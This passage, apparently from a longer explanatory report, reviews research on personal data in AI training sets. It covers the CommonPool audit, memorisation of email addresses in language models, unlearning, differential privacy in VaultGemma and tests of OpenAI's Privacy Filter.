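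To get a count of résumés that they could scale up, the researchers ran a keyword search, which produced 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and counted a document only if a public profile or news article matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168 documents.

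| Finding | Verified in the sample | Estimate for the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Images with real faces but no box | 854 of 100,000 images | 100–119 million |
| Résumés matched to a public profile | 168 of 12.8 million pairs | 136,000–200,000 |
| Names linked to orientation, religion or race | 142 examples | – |
| Identity documents and payment cards | Examples only | – |

The résumé estimate comes from multiplying 168 by 1,000 and allowing for sampling error. The audit's headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of the resulting range. The true number of résumés is probably much higher, because the searches covered only English, the text-reading software recognised 68% of the words in a test, and many genuine job-seekers have no public profile. If all 805 documents were real, the full pool would contain about 800,000 résumés.

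The audit also checked the metadata that cameras store in image files, which the download script extracts and saves. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. When the researchers re-read 5,000 of these, 28.6% had precise coordinates, which can reveal where someone lives. At that rate, the full pool would have about 29 million such images.

### Why the face detector missed so many people

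The curators' own test predicted misses on this scale. They ran SCRFD on 3,293 random images from the pool and published a recall of 90.53%, a precision of 75.87% and an accuracy of 93.87%. Together, these figures imply that about 528 of the images (16%) had visible faces and that the detector failed on about 50 of them. For the full pool, that gives

12.8 billion × 0.16 × (1 − 0.9053) ≈ 194 million images.

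The audit's estimate is lower because it uses a narrower definition of failure. Gadre and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the detector missed any clearly visible face, so a group photograph with one unblurred person counted. Hong and colleagues counted only images in which SCRFD found no face at all. They used Amazon's Rekognition detector to find candidates, so they also left out faces that both programs missed.

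A better detector would have helped only a little. Rekognition's recall on the curators' test was 93.75%, which would still have left about 128 million failures. The curators could also have lowered SCRFD's threshold. That would have blurred more cartoons and patches of background, but those errors do less harm than a missed face, which exposes a real person.

Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, the area of a 20-by-20 square. To save computation, the curators had shrunk each image to 224 pixels across before looking for faces, which reduces a 20-pixel-wide face in a 512-pixel image to about 9 pixels. Few people could recognise a stranger from a face that was only 20 pixels wide in the original image, so the figure of 100 million overstates how many people could be identified from the pictures alone.

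The caption or the image often gives other clues to a person's identity. Of the 854 faces that the blurring missed, 52 appeared with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 clearly belonged to children under 13. Extrapolated to the whole dataset, nearly 7 million images show an unblurred face with a name.

Even perfect face detection would offer weak protection, because users can turn off the blurring with one setting. The curators distribute links to the images, so they cannot stop anyone from downloading the originals. The published table also gives the position of every detected face, which would help anyone trying to collect faces.

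Users training image classifiers have little reason to turn the blurring off. In the curators' tests, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 28.7% to 28.2% with one choice of training data and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another. The curators acknowledge that blurring may harm models that generate pictures of people more. Developers of those models, which could reproduce someone's face, therefore have the most reason to turn it off.

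### Does it matter if the data was already public?

The curators didn't claim to have removed all personal data, and they warn in the documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset" and that face blurring may fail. They describe CommonPool as a research artefact and call building products on it "incredibly irresponsible".

However, their licence allows commercial use of the table. LAION's researchers had also advised against using LAION-5B in products without careful checks, but the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained image generators on parts of it. It is unclear whether any commercial model has been trained on CommonPool.

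No ethics board formally reviewed CommonPool. The curators cited LAION's reasoning that its dataset needed no review because the researchers didn't interact with the people shown and the data was already public. After someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION researcher similarly argued that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION hosted none of them.

This defence has some merit. A photo of a credit card posted online exposes the card whether or not a dataset links to it, and if the host deletes the photo, the link stops working. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample had failed. Of the 168 verified résumés, 54 came from bing.net, a domain that Microsoft's search engine uses, so people could probably already find many of them with an image search. The audit's method also selected people with a public profile, whose job histories were not secret.

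Hong and colleagues reply that people share information with a particular audience in mind. Someone who posted a résumé in 2015 wanted employers to read it and could not have expected it to train an image generator. They also point to practical obscurity, the legal term for the protection people have when facts about them are scattered and hard to find. A table that gathers billions of links, captions and face positions weakens that protection.

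Deleting the original post or image doesn't undo the exposure. The researchers traced one social security number to a document that its owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different site, which would have stayed online even if the owner had deleted the post. Captions stay in CommonPool's table after an image disappears, and earlier users keep the images they downloaded. A model trained on the data may also reproduce some of it.

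The argument that public data adds little harm is therefore fairly strong for a job history that also appears on LinkedIn, but weak for the child in hospital, who didn't publish the picture, and for anyone who posted something by mistake and later removed it.

Privacy laws differ in how they treat public data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for it, so anyone subject to the law needs a legal basis to use a photograph from an open website. The GDPR restricts sensitive data such as health records more tightly, except for facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and that exception would not cover the child's picture.

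California's privacy law exempts "publicly available" information. The exemption covers government records, widely distributed media, and anything a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made public. It does not cover information the person shared with a restricted audience. Oregon's law has a similar exemption.

Hong and colleagues argue that a company using CommonPool can't meet the "reasonable basis" test, because crawling doesn't reveal who uploaded a picture, for whom, or whether it came from a data breach. If they are right, almost no large crawl could rely on that part of the exemption. They accept that some items would still qualify, such as photographs from news sites, so the dispute is largely about whether a company must check each item before using it, which it can't do by hand for 12.8 billion pairs.

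California's law probably doesn't cover the curators, because it applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. It would cover a large technology company that trained on their dataset.

### Names and sensitive facts in text corpora

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) had already looked for personal data in two text datasets, C4 and the Pile. They used definitions from several countries to sort personal data by type and risk, then searched for high-risk items such as email addresses and credit card numbers. They also compared pattern matching with automatic detectors and found shortcomings in current methods.

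Names made up 97.3% of the PII that Presidio detected in C4 and 96.1% in the Pile. Most of these names may be harmless, so a total count of PII is a poor measure of risk. A name becomes sensitive when the text connects it to something like an illness or an arrest.

Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, searched for those connections. Japanese law gives special protection to eleven kinds of facts about identifiable living people, including race, beliefs, medical history, disability and criminal record. Organisations generally need a person's consent to collect such facts, and the law protects personal information even after a newspaper or website has published it. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI to keep such data out of its training sets.

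The researchers used software to search 2.61 million Japanese web texts for people's names and found them in 1.06 million. Two small language models then checked those texts for sensitive facts about the people named. The researchers kept the 2,373 texts that both models flagged, requiring one of the models to report a confidence of at least 0.8. A larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, checked these texts, and 1,216 remained after some manual corrections. More than half concerned medical history or disability. Another 65 concerned sexual orientation or gender identity, which Japan's list of sensitive data omits.

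That is one text in about 2,100, but the real share is probably several times higher. One of the small models, Gemma, flagged 72,262 texts on its own, and 11 of the 100 that the researchers checked were in fact sensitive. This suggests about 8,000 sensitive texts, or one in 330, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from 4,000 to 14,000. Requiring two models to agree gave the researchers cleaner training examples but missed most of the sensitive texts.

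The researchers trained faster classifiers on 954 of the 1,216 texts, which covered illness, disability and crime. The classifiers did well on held-out examples from the same collection but much worse on the wider set of web texts, where two people checked what each classifier had flagged.

| Classifier | Precision on held-out examples | Precision on web texts | Time for 184 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
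| LightGBM, using word counts | 89% | 22–23% | Under a day on 8 processor cores |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | Over 95% | 45–47% | Over a month on 8 AI chips |
| gpt-oss-120b, without extra training | – | 69–71% | – |

About half of the texts that ModernBERT flagged discussed illness, crime or disability without linking it to a named living person, and these made up most of its mistakes. For example, an article may name a cancer specialist and describe the disease without identifying any patient. A classifier has to work out whom each fact is about, and the name and the fact may be paragraphs apart. The held-out examples were also easier, because the harmless ones were texts that both small models had classified as harmless.

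Minamoto and colleagues propose using a fast classifier to find texts on sensitive topics and a stronger model to decide which of those texts expose someone. Their search started from full names, so it would miss a text that identified a patient only by address or as the owner of the town's only bakery.

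## What models memorise when personal data is added or removed

If a developer deleted every text in a corpus that exposes a private person and retrained the model, the new model could not repeat a phone number that appeared only in those texts. But the deletion could expose somebody else, because what a model reveals about one person also depends on which other people's details are in its training data.

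Researchers have recovered names, email addresses and phone numbers from trained language models since at least 2021, mostly by testing finished models. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tracked email addresses throughout training, then changed which addresses the training data contained.

### Following email addresses through training

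Most of their experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and they repeated some with Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles after inserting real addresses from the published emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Each address appeared once, and they first checked that the original models did not produce any of them. They also ran a version with transcripts of congressional hearings instead of Wikipedia.

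They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and had each copy continue 25,000 short snippets of ordinary web text. An address counted as memorised if it appeared in full in any continuation. Other snippets might have brought out more, so the counts are minimums. The researchers sorted the addresses into four groups:

| Group | Right after reading the address | In a later copy |
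|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The model produces it | – |
| Retained | The model produces it | The model still produces it |
| Forgotten | The model produces it | The model no longer produces it |
| Assisted | The model does not produce it | The model now produces it |

The models kept forgetting some addresses and memorising others until training ended, and some forgotten addresses became memorised again. When the developer stops training therefore partly determines whose addresses a released model exposes.

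### How later text brings out earlier addresses

Assisted memorisation accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation.

Whether these addresses surfaced depended partly on the text that followed them, not just on how long training continued. Borkar and colleagues took four of the addresses, returned to the point in training where each had appeared, and continued from there seven times, using different text. On average, an address surfaced in only about 36% of the runs.

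Text that shared names with the address mattered most. The researchers took 177 assisted addresses, removed later passages containing the names in those addresses, and retrained the model. Only 10 of the 177 (6%) still surfaced, compared with 36% when the later text was merely different, although that 36% comes from just four addresses. A model may thus train on john.mccarthy@example.org without memorising it, then begin to produce it after training on text about other people called John or McCarthy.

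Borkar and colleagues warn that if a company fine-tunes a model on its customers' messages, the model might similarly begin to output addresses from the original developer's training data, even if the developer's tests had found no such leaks. However, their experiments tracked addresses only within fine-tuning.

### Adding some people and removing others

To study the effect of adding data, the researchers made ten training sets with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses, each including everything in the smaller sets. They fine-tuned a fresh model on each set. The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283.

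Some increase was expected because the second model had twice as many addresses to reveal. But the addresses already in the smaller sets also became easier to extract. Training on the full set revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the smallest set's addresses as training on that set alone. The baseline for that multiple is probably only a handful of addresses, since even half the data yielded only 57. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for its size, because 41 of 45 comparisons between smaller and larger sets showed one. However, these comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments.

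Removing some people's data from the training set can also expose other people's. Suppose a model has been trained on the email addresses of three invented people, Maria Lopez, Maria Lowe and Maria Lund, and has generated "maria." in an email address. The table gives the probability of each continuation, assuming that deleting an address doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others.

| Continuation | Original model | Without Lopez | Without Lopez and Lowe |
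|---|---|---|---|
| lopez@example.org | 45% | – | – |
| lowe@example.org | 33% | 60% | – |
| lund@example.org | 22% | 40% | 100% |

If the model always writes the most likely continuation, it reveals only Lopez's address. She asks the developer to delete it, the developer retrains the model without it, and the model now reveals Lowe's address. If Lowe's address is removed in the same way, the model reveals Lund's.

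Borkar and colleagues found this pattern with the Enron addresses. They deleted every address the model had revealed, retrained it on the rest and repeated the test with the same snippets. Other addresses surfaced, and this stopped only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether randomness in training explained this, they trained five more models on the data with nothing deleted. These revealed fewer unique addresses than the models trained after deletions.

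The original model was already close to outputting the newly exposed addresses, since it gave them about the same probability as the ones it had revealed. In the invented example, the original model had also memorised Lowe's address, and repeated random sampling would eventually have produced it. The deletion only made it the most likely answer.

This also explains how adding and removing people can both expose others. Adding addresses led the model to reveal more people from a fixed group, while removing addresses changed which people it revealed, even if the total fell. The researchers also sampled the model's words with some randomness when they measured the increase from added addresses, but always took the most likely word in the deletion experiments. After a deletion, a developer would have to test whether the model reveals anyone who remains in the data, as well as the person who asked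 to be removed.

### How much a model can guess from the prompt

A model can produce a correct email address without having memorised it. Given the name Paul Martin, it might guess paul.martin@gmail.com because many people have addresses of that form. Luo, Chen and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) that earlier studies had often counted such guesses as leaks.

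They measured how much of the answer the prompt already contains. If *s* is the personal detail and *p* is the prompt, the overlap is

*c* = (length of the longest string that *s* and *p* share) / (length of *s*),

after removing punctuation and capitals. An overlap of 0 means that the prompt gives nothing away, and 1 means that it contains the whole answer. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ separately, ignore endings such as ".org", and average the two by length. Take the prompt "name: Anna Keller, email:" and the address anna.keller@example.org. The prompt contains all 10 letters of "annakeller" but, by coincidence, only 2 consecutive letters of "example", so the overlap is 12/17, or 0.71. Luo and colleagues count a recovery as evidence of memorisation only if the overlap is low.

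Researchers tested three models from the mGPT family in 32 languages. The models were trained on mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, so the researchers could look up which personal details were in the training data. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the text that came just before an address or phone number in the corpus and had the model continue it.

| Model | Emails recovered | Overlap if recovered / if not | Phone numbers recovered | Overlap if recovered / if not |
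|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 / 0.50 | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 0.89 / 0.50 | 91 (0.19%) | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 0.90 / 0.50 | 17 (0.03%) | 0.89 / 0.18 |

Counting only prompts with an overlap below 0.5 reduced the recovery rate almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two. The largest model still recovered one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and one address in a Belarusian text with an overlap of 0.

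The test of associative memorisation gave the models a person's name, sometimes with another detail, and asked for that person's email address or phone number. With prompts in the language of each text, the models recovered at most 0.06% of the email addresses and almost no phone numbers. About 80% of the recovered addresses were at common public providers, mostly Gmail, and usually consisted of the person's name. With English prompts, the two larger models recovered about 0.1% of the addresses, and most of the increase came from Gmail addresses.

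The best evidence for guessing comes from 16,826 examples whose addresses were not in the training data, so the model can't have memorised them. At any given level of overlap, the largest model recovered these addresses about as often as those in the training data.

The researchers also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone, to test for what they call extractable memorisation. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, less than 0.3% of its answers in each case. Luo and colleagues call this negligible. Two thousand real phone numbers is not a trivial count, but a reader would have no way to pick them out from roughly 740,000 answers. Some were probably coincidences, since a large corpus contains so many phone numbers that an invented one will sometimes match.

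Membership tests are used to detect whether a given text was in the training data. Eight kinds of membership test scored between 0.5 and 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results greatly reduce estimates that count every correct completion as a leak, at least for models whose pretraining data included the details, but they reduce the estimates for Enron less. Luo and colleagues retested GPT-J, an open model used in earlier studies, on the Enron emails in its training data. It recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%, and the average overlap was 0.77 for recovered addresses and 0.55 for the others. That gap is much narrower than for the mGPT models, so guessing probably explains fewer of the recoveries. GPT-J recovered only 28 addresses from names alone.

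A high overlap also doesn't prove that a model guessed, because it may have memorised an address that it could have guessed anyway. The method leaves such cases out, so it can undercount memorisation. Luo and colleagues studied only what models write, not their weights or the effects of fine-tuning.

Their criticism therefore applies only partly to Borkar and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models and prompted them with random web text that would rarely name the right person. Assisted memorisation is more open to doubt because it depends on shared names. A model might be combining a familiar first name, a familiar surname and "@enron.com" into an address that happens to be in the data. Counting the Enron addresses that a model produces without having trained on them would help to settle this.

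The size of the training set also helps explain why the two studies differ. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies and other texts up to 256 times each into pretraining corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus. Borkar and colleagues inserted addresses into a dataset of only about two million words, where each one had far more influence.

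Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget sensitive text that appears early in training and is not repeated. They recommend placing such text early and diluting it with more data. Early placement may protect people less than this finding suggests, because Borkar's models forgot some addresses and later reproduced them.

### Removing repeated addresses

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely, but it usually removes only repeated pages or long passages, so it can miss an address that occurs in hundreds of different messages. One address appeared 879 times in a sample of 10,000 Enron emails that Joshi and Smith (2025) used for *Randomized Masked Finetuning*.

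One experiment compared two ways of leaving only one copy of each email address in the fine-tuning data. Without either measure, the fine-tuned model revealed about 0.3% of the 24,480 addresses, or roughly 75. Removing the message headers that contained repeated addresses cut that number by 69% but raised the model's perplexity by 24%. Keeping the first copy of each address and replacing the others with made-up addresses cut it by 81% and raised perplexity by only 6%. The made-up addresses combine parts of real ones, so a few may belong to someone.

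Removing repeats can't solve the whole problem, because every address in Borkar's experiments appeared only once. Repetition may matter less for some kinds of data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found no consistent link between how often a detail occurred and how easily it could be recovered. Cities and email addresses followed different patterns in its two datasets, and dates of birth were hard to recover in both. The Goldfish loss used for Apertus limits the effect of repetition, but less so for short strings such as phone numbers.

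### Suppressing data after training

Retraining a large model for each deletion request would cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget particular data, which they call unlearning. Most tests of unlearning check only whether the model still outputs the data, so they can't show whether the data was erased or only hidden.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's details could change only its own 5% of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew where the models stored the data. They then applied existing unlearning methods to three of the groups, targeting email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences.

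The removal methods worked well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly missed the weights that stored the personal details, and attacks designed to recover the data could bring it back. A simple method did much better when the researchers specified which weights to change. Nobody knows which weights to change in an ordinary model, where one person's details may also share weights with everything else the model has learned.

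A lower probability is even weaker evidence of removal than a changed answer. If a model gives the correct next digit of a phone number a probability of 90%, and an intervention lowers it to 60%, the correct digit is still the most likely one. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) examined a method that researchers often judge by such drops in probability. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. It finds a feature that seems to represent, say, patients' names, and pushes the activity away from it.

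Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They tested each of these four kinds of data at three layers per model, for a total of 36 cases. They compared each intervention with a change of the same size in a random direction.

| Requirement | Cases that passed |
|---|---|
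| The correct detail becomes clearly less probable | 17 of 36 |
| It also falls in the ranking of likely answers, and both effects are at least five times those of a random push | 1 of 36 |

In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random pushes lowered the probability more than the chosen features did for all four kinds of data. Any large enough disturbance can lower the probability a model gives to a phone number and to many other outputs. In two of the cases that failed the stricter test, the intervention also lowered the models' accuracy on tests of medical and general knowledge by 12 to 34 percentage points. In the one case that passed, names in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed by at most one point.

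That one success shows that a method can pass the stricter test. The study covers only one family of methods on medium-sized models, so other kinds of suppression may do better. Still, a developer who reports only that a model is less likely to produce a person's details has not shown that the model no longer stores them.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one piece of training data can affect a model. Let *M* be the training process, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single item. For every set of possible results *S*, the process must satisfy

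Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less a single item can change the result. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where an item is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Since e² is about 7.4, training on one additional sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. Suppose a person's phone number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing the number in answer to a particular question. Training with that sequence would raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

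To do this, the training software calculates how each sequence would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, sums the changes from about 518,000 sequences and adds random noise. The noise hides the influence of a single sequence but not patterns that many sequences share. Google also applied its usual filters for personal data.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a detail is repeated, because each copy counts as a separate item. For a detail in two sequences, the limit is e⁴, or about 55 times. For one in seven, it is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million times, which is no protection in practice. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. These limits describe the worst case, and the actual effect may be far smaller. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs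 in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

Tests of the finished model, VaultGemma, fit this description. Google checked about a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead used passages that recur in a public corpus. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, about 30% less than comparable models.

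Training with differential privacy takes a lot of computation and makes models less capable. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, more than three times as many as Apertus, whose larger version has 70 times as many parameters. Even so, Google says VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 XL from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) and show the share of correct claims in articles the models wrote, as judged by software that consulted Wikipedia.

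| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. It got 50.3% of its claims right on science and 49.4% on AI.

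The science result is the most striking because GPT-2 XL is older than the Wikipedia articles in the test, while VaultGemma had probably trained on them. Ramesh and colleagues also point out that private models make false statements about what they failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. This is a serious fault in a model that answers medical or legal questions.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. VaultGemma learns common facts at a stricter ε of 2, helped by its very large batches. However, training with noise can't distinguish a rare fact about a disease from a rare fact about a patient.

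The guarantee also applies to each sequence separately rather than to each person. If the bakery owner appears in a dozen local news reports, each report is protected separately, and the model may still learn what they have in common. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as a single item where the developer knows which data belongs to which user. That is possible for customer accounts, but a web crawl rarely records which pages concern the same person.

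## OpenAI Privacy Filter and the masking of personal data in prompts

Unlike differential privacy, masking removes personal details from text before a model receives it, so it can protect prompts as well as training data. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight masking model small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. OpenAI uses an adapted version in its own privacy work.

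Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of personal data: names, street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI trained it to mask names, contact details and dates only if they identify a private person, so a company's customer-service number should stay in the text.

### From tokens to masked names and dates

To build Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) started from a small language model similar to gpt-oss, its family of open models. It replaced the part that predicts the next token with a classifier, then trained the resulting model on labelled public and synthetic text. Privacy Filter labels every token in one pass and uses the words on both sides of each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the words before it.

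OpenAI Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and sends each token through four of them. Processing a token takes about 100 million arithmetic operations, a third of what HarmFormer needs.

Take this invented email:

> Hi April, please move our 3 May meeting to 10 May. May Lund, born on 3 May 1990, will join us. Her number is 079 555 01 23.

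Apertus's patterns find email addresses and bank account numbers by their format, but format doesn't help much here. A rule that looks for a number followed by a month would mask all three dates, so April would no longer know when the meeting is. A list of first names would flag "May" four times, although it is a name only once. Privacy Filter can use the word "born" to tell the date of birth from the meeting dates, and "Hi" to recognise that April is a person.

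Each token gets one of 33 labels. The label O means that the token is outside any personal detail. Each of the eight categories has four more labels, for a token that begins a detail (B), lies inside it (I), ends it (E) or is the whole of it (S). The correct labels for part of the email are:

| May | Lund | , | born | on | 3 | May | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-person | E-person | O | O | O | B-date | I-date | E-date |

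The classifier gives each token a probability for every label. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the probabilities for the name are:

| Label | "May" | "Lund" |
|---|---|---|
| S-person | 45% | 10% |
| B-person | 40% | 0% |
| E-person | 0% | 80% |
| O | 15% | 10% |

Choosing each label separately would give S for "May" and E for "Lund". The E is invalid because it marks the end of a name and no label marks the beginning. Software that discarded the invalid label would mask "May" and leave the surname in the email.

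To prevent this, Privacy Filter chooses the best valid sequence of labels with the Viterbi algorithm. A B or I label must lead to an I or E label of the same category, and after an O, E or S label, the next token must be outside or start a new detail. For a sequence of labels *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the score is

score = Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ) + Σ *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ),

where *p* is the classifier's probability for a label and *b* is an adjustment for moving from one label to the next. Forbidden moves are ruled out. With all other adjustments at zero, B followed by E scores highest, because 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The next best sequences, S followed by S or O, reach only 0.045. The filter therefore masks "May Lund" as one name.

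A 30-token email has more than 10⁴⁵ possible label sequences. At each token, the algorithm keeps only the best sequence ending in each of the 33 labels, so it doesn't have to check every sequence.

Users can change six of the adjustments to make the filter stricter or more lenient. All six are zero by default, according to Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for developers who build the filter into apps. Suppose the classifier gives "April" a probability of 0.4 of being a name and 0.6 of not being part of a personal detail. Adding 0.5 to the score for starting a personal detail multiplies the 0.4 by about 1.65, to 0.66. This exceeds 0.6, so the filter masks the name. The same change also makes the filter mask more harmless words.

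With these labels, the ideal result is:

> Hi [PERSON], please move our 3 May meeting to 10 May. [PERSON], born on [DATE], will join us. Her number is [PHONE].

The released model doesn't always make such fine distinctions. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date and a project's file number as an account number, though neither fits OpenAI's own definitions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that dates made up 44.5% of the filter's false positives on 100 synthetic texts.

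The filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a long book, but it cannot link details that are far apart. In each of its eight layers, a token draws only on the 128 tokens on either side, so text more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the classifier's probabilities for that token. OpenAI tested this with texts that introduce a code word for an account number and give the number much later. The filter missed more of the numbers as the distance increased.

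### OpenAI's tests

On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages, Privacy Filter had a precision (*P*) of 94.04% and a recall (*R*) of 98.04%. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), was 96%.

OpenAI also published a score of 97.43% on a corrected version of the test, with a precision of 96.79% and a recall of 98.08%. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the April document, explains the correction. The researchers had GPT-5.4 review text that the filter had masked but the dataset had not labelled. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of these passages to be real personal data, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 that they checked. The researchers did not correct the filter's apparent misses, because GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 85% of those. The correction is probably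 fair, but it mostly raises precision and provides little information about recall.

These scores are also measured per token. When the filter must find the exact start and end of each personal detail, its F1 is 92.6% on the original test and 94.2% on the corrected one.

The filter's F1 score was much lower, at 54%, on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions. Further training on 10% of the SPY training examples raised it to 96%, partly because the filter learned the dataset's unusual rules. SPY counts only the questioner's details as personal data, so masking the name of the questioner's doctor is a mistake. SPY's labels would therefore be unsuitable training data for a hospital that wants every name masked, but the result shows that a developer can adapt the filter to a different policy with little data.

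The filter depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this with short English texts in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the personal detail, after it, or not at all.

| Detail | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
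| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or other secret | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Street address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

Some misses are reasonable when the context gives no clue, because a string of digits on its own could be a part number. The results for street addresses are harder to excuse, since the filter missed more than half of them even when they were clearly labeled as addresses.

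The filter's recall on PII-Masking-300k ranged from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French. On synthetic texts in 13 other languages, it ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. In another test, where a clue preceded each personal detail, recall was 95.6% in English and between 71.5% and 82.1% in 11 other languages. The size of that gap is uncertain because the model card also lists a recall of 86.3% for the same number of English texts of the same kind, without explaining the difference.

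### Tests by other researchers

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. The table shows F1 scores for exact matches in English. Presidio is the open-source Microsoft tool used in the CommonPool audit, and GPT-4o was instructed to list all the PII.

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text | 85.5% | 43.1% | 54.3% |
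| Customer support | 59.6% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Finance | 55.4% | 38.8% | 57.6% |
| Medical questions (SPY) | 46.4% | 27.3% | 70.2% |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 45.3% | 28.5% | 58.7% |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all five. The SPY labelling rule partly explains its low scores on medical and legal questions, since recall was about 82% but precision was only about 32%. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did much better against the same labels. But GPT-4o is not a substitute for most users, because it requires sending the unmasked text to a remote server.

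The filter's results also varied by type of personal data. In the customer-support texts, its F1 was 97.5% for email addresses and 92% for phone numbers, but 39.4% for names and 30.4% for street addresses. Names and street addresses vary more from place to place than email addresses do.

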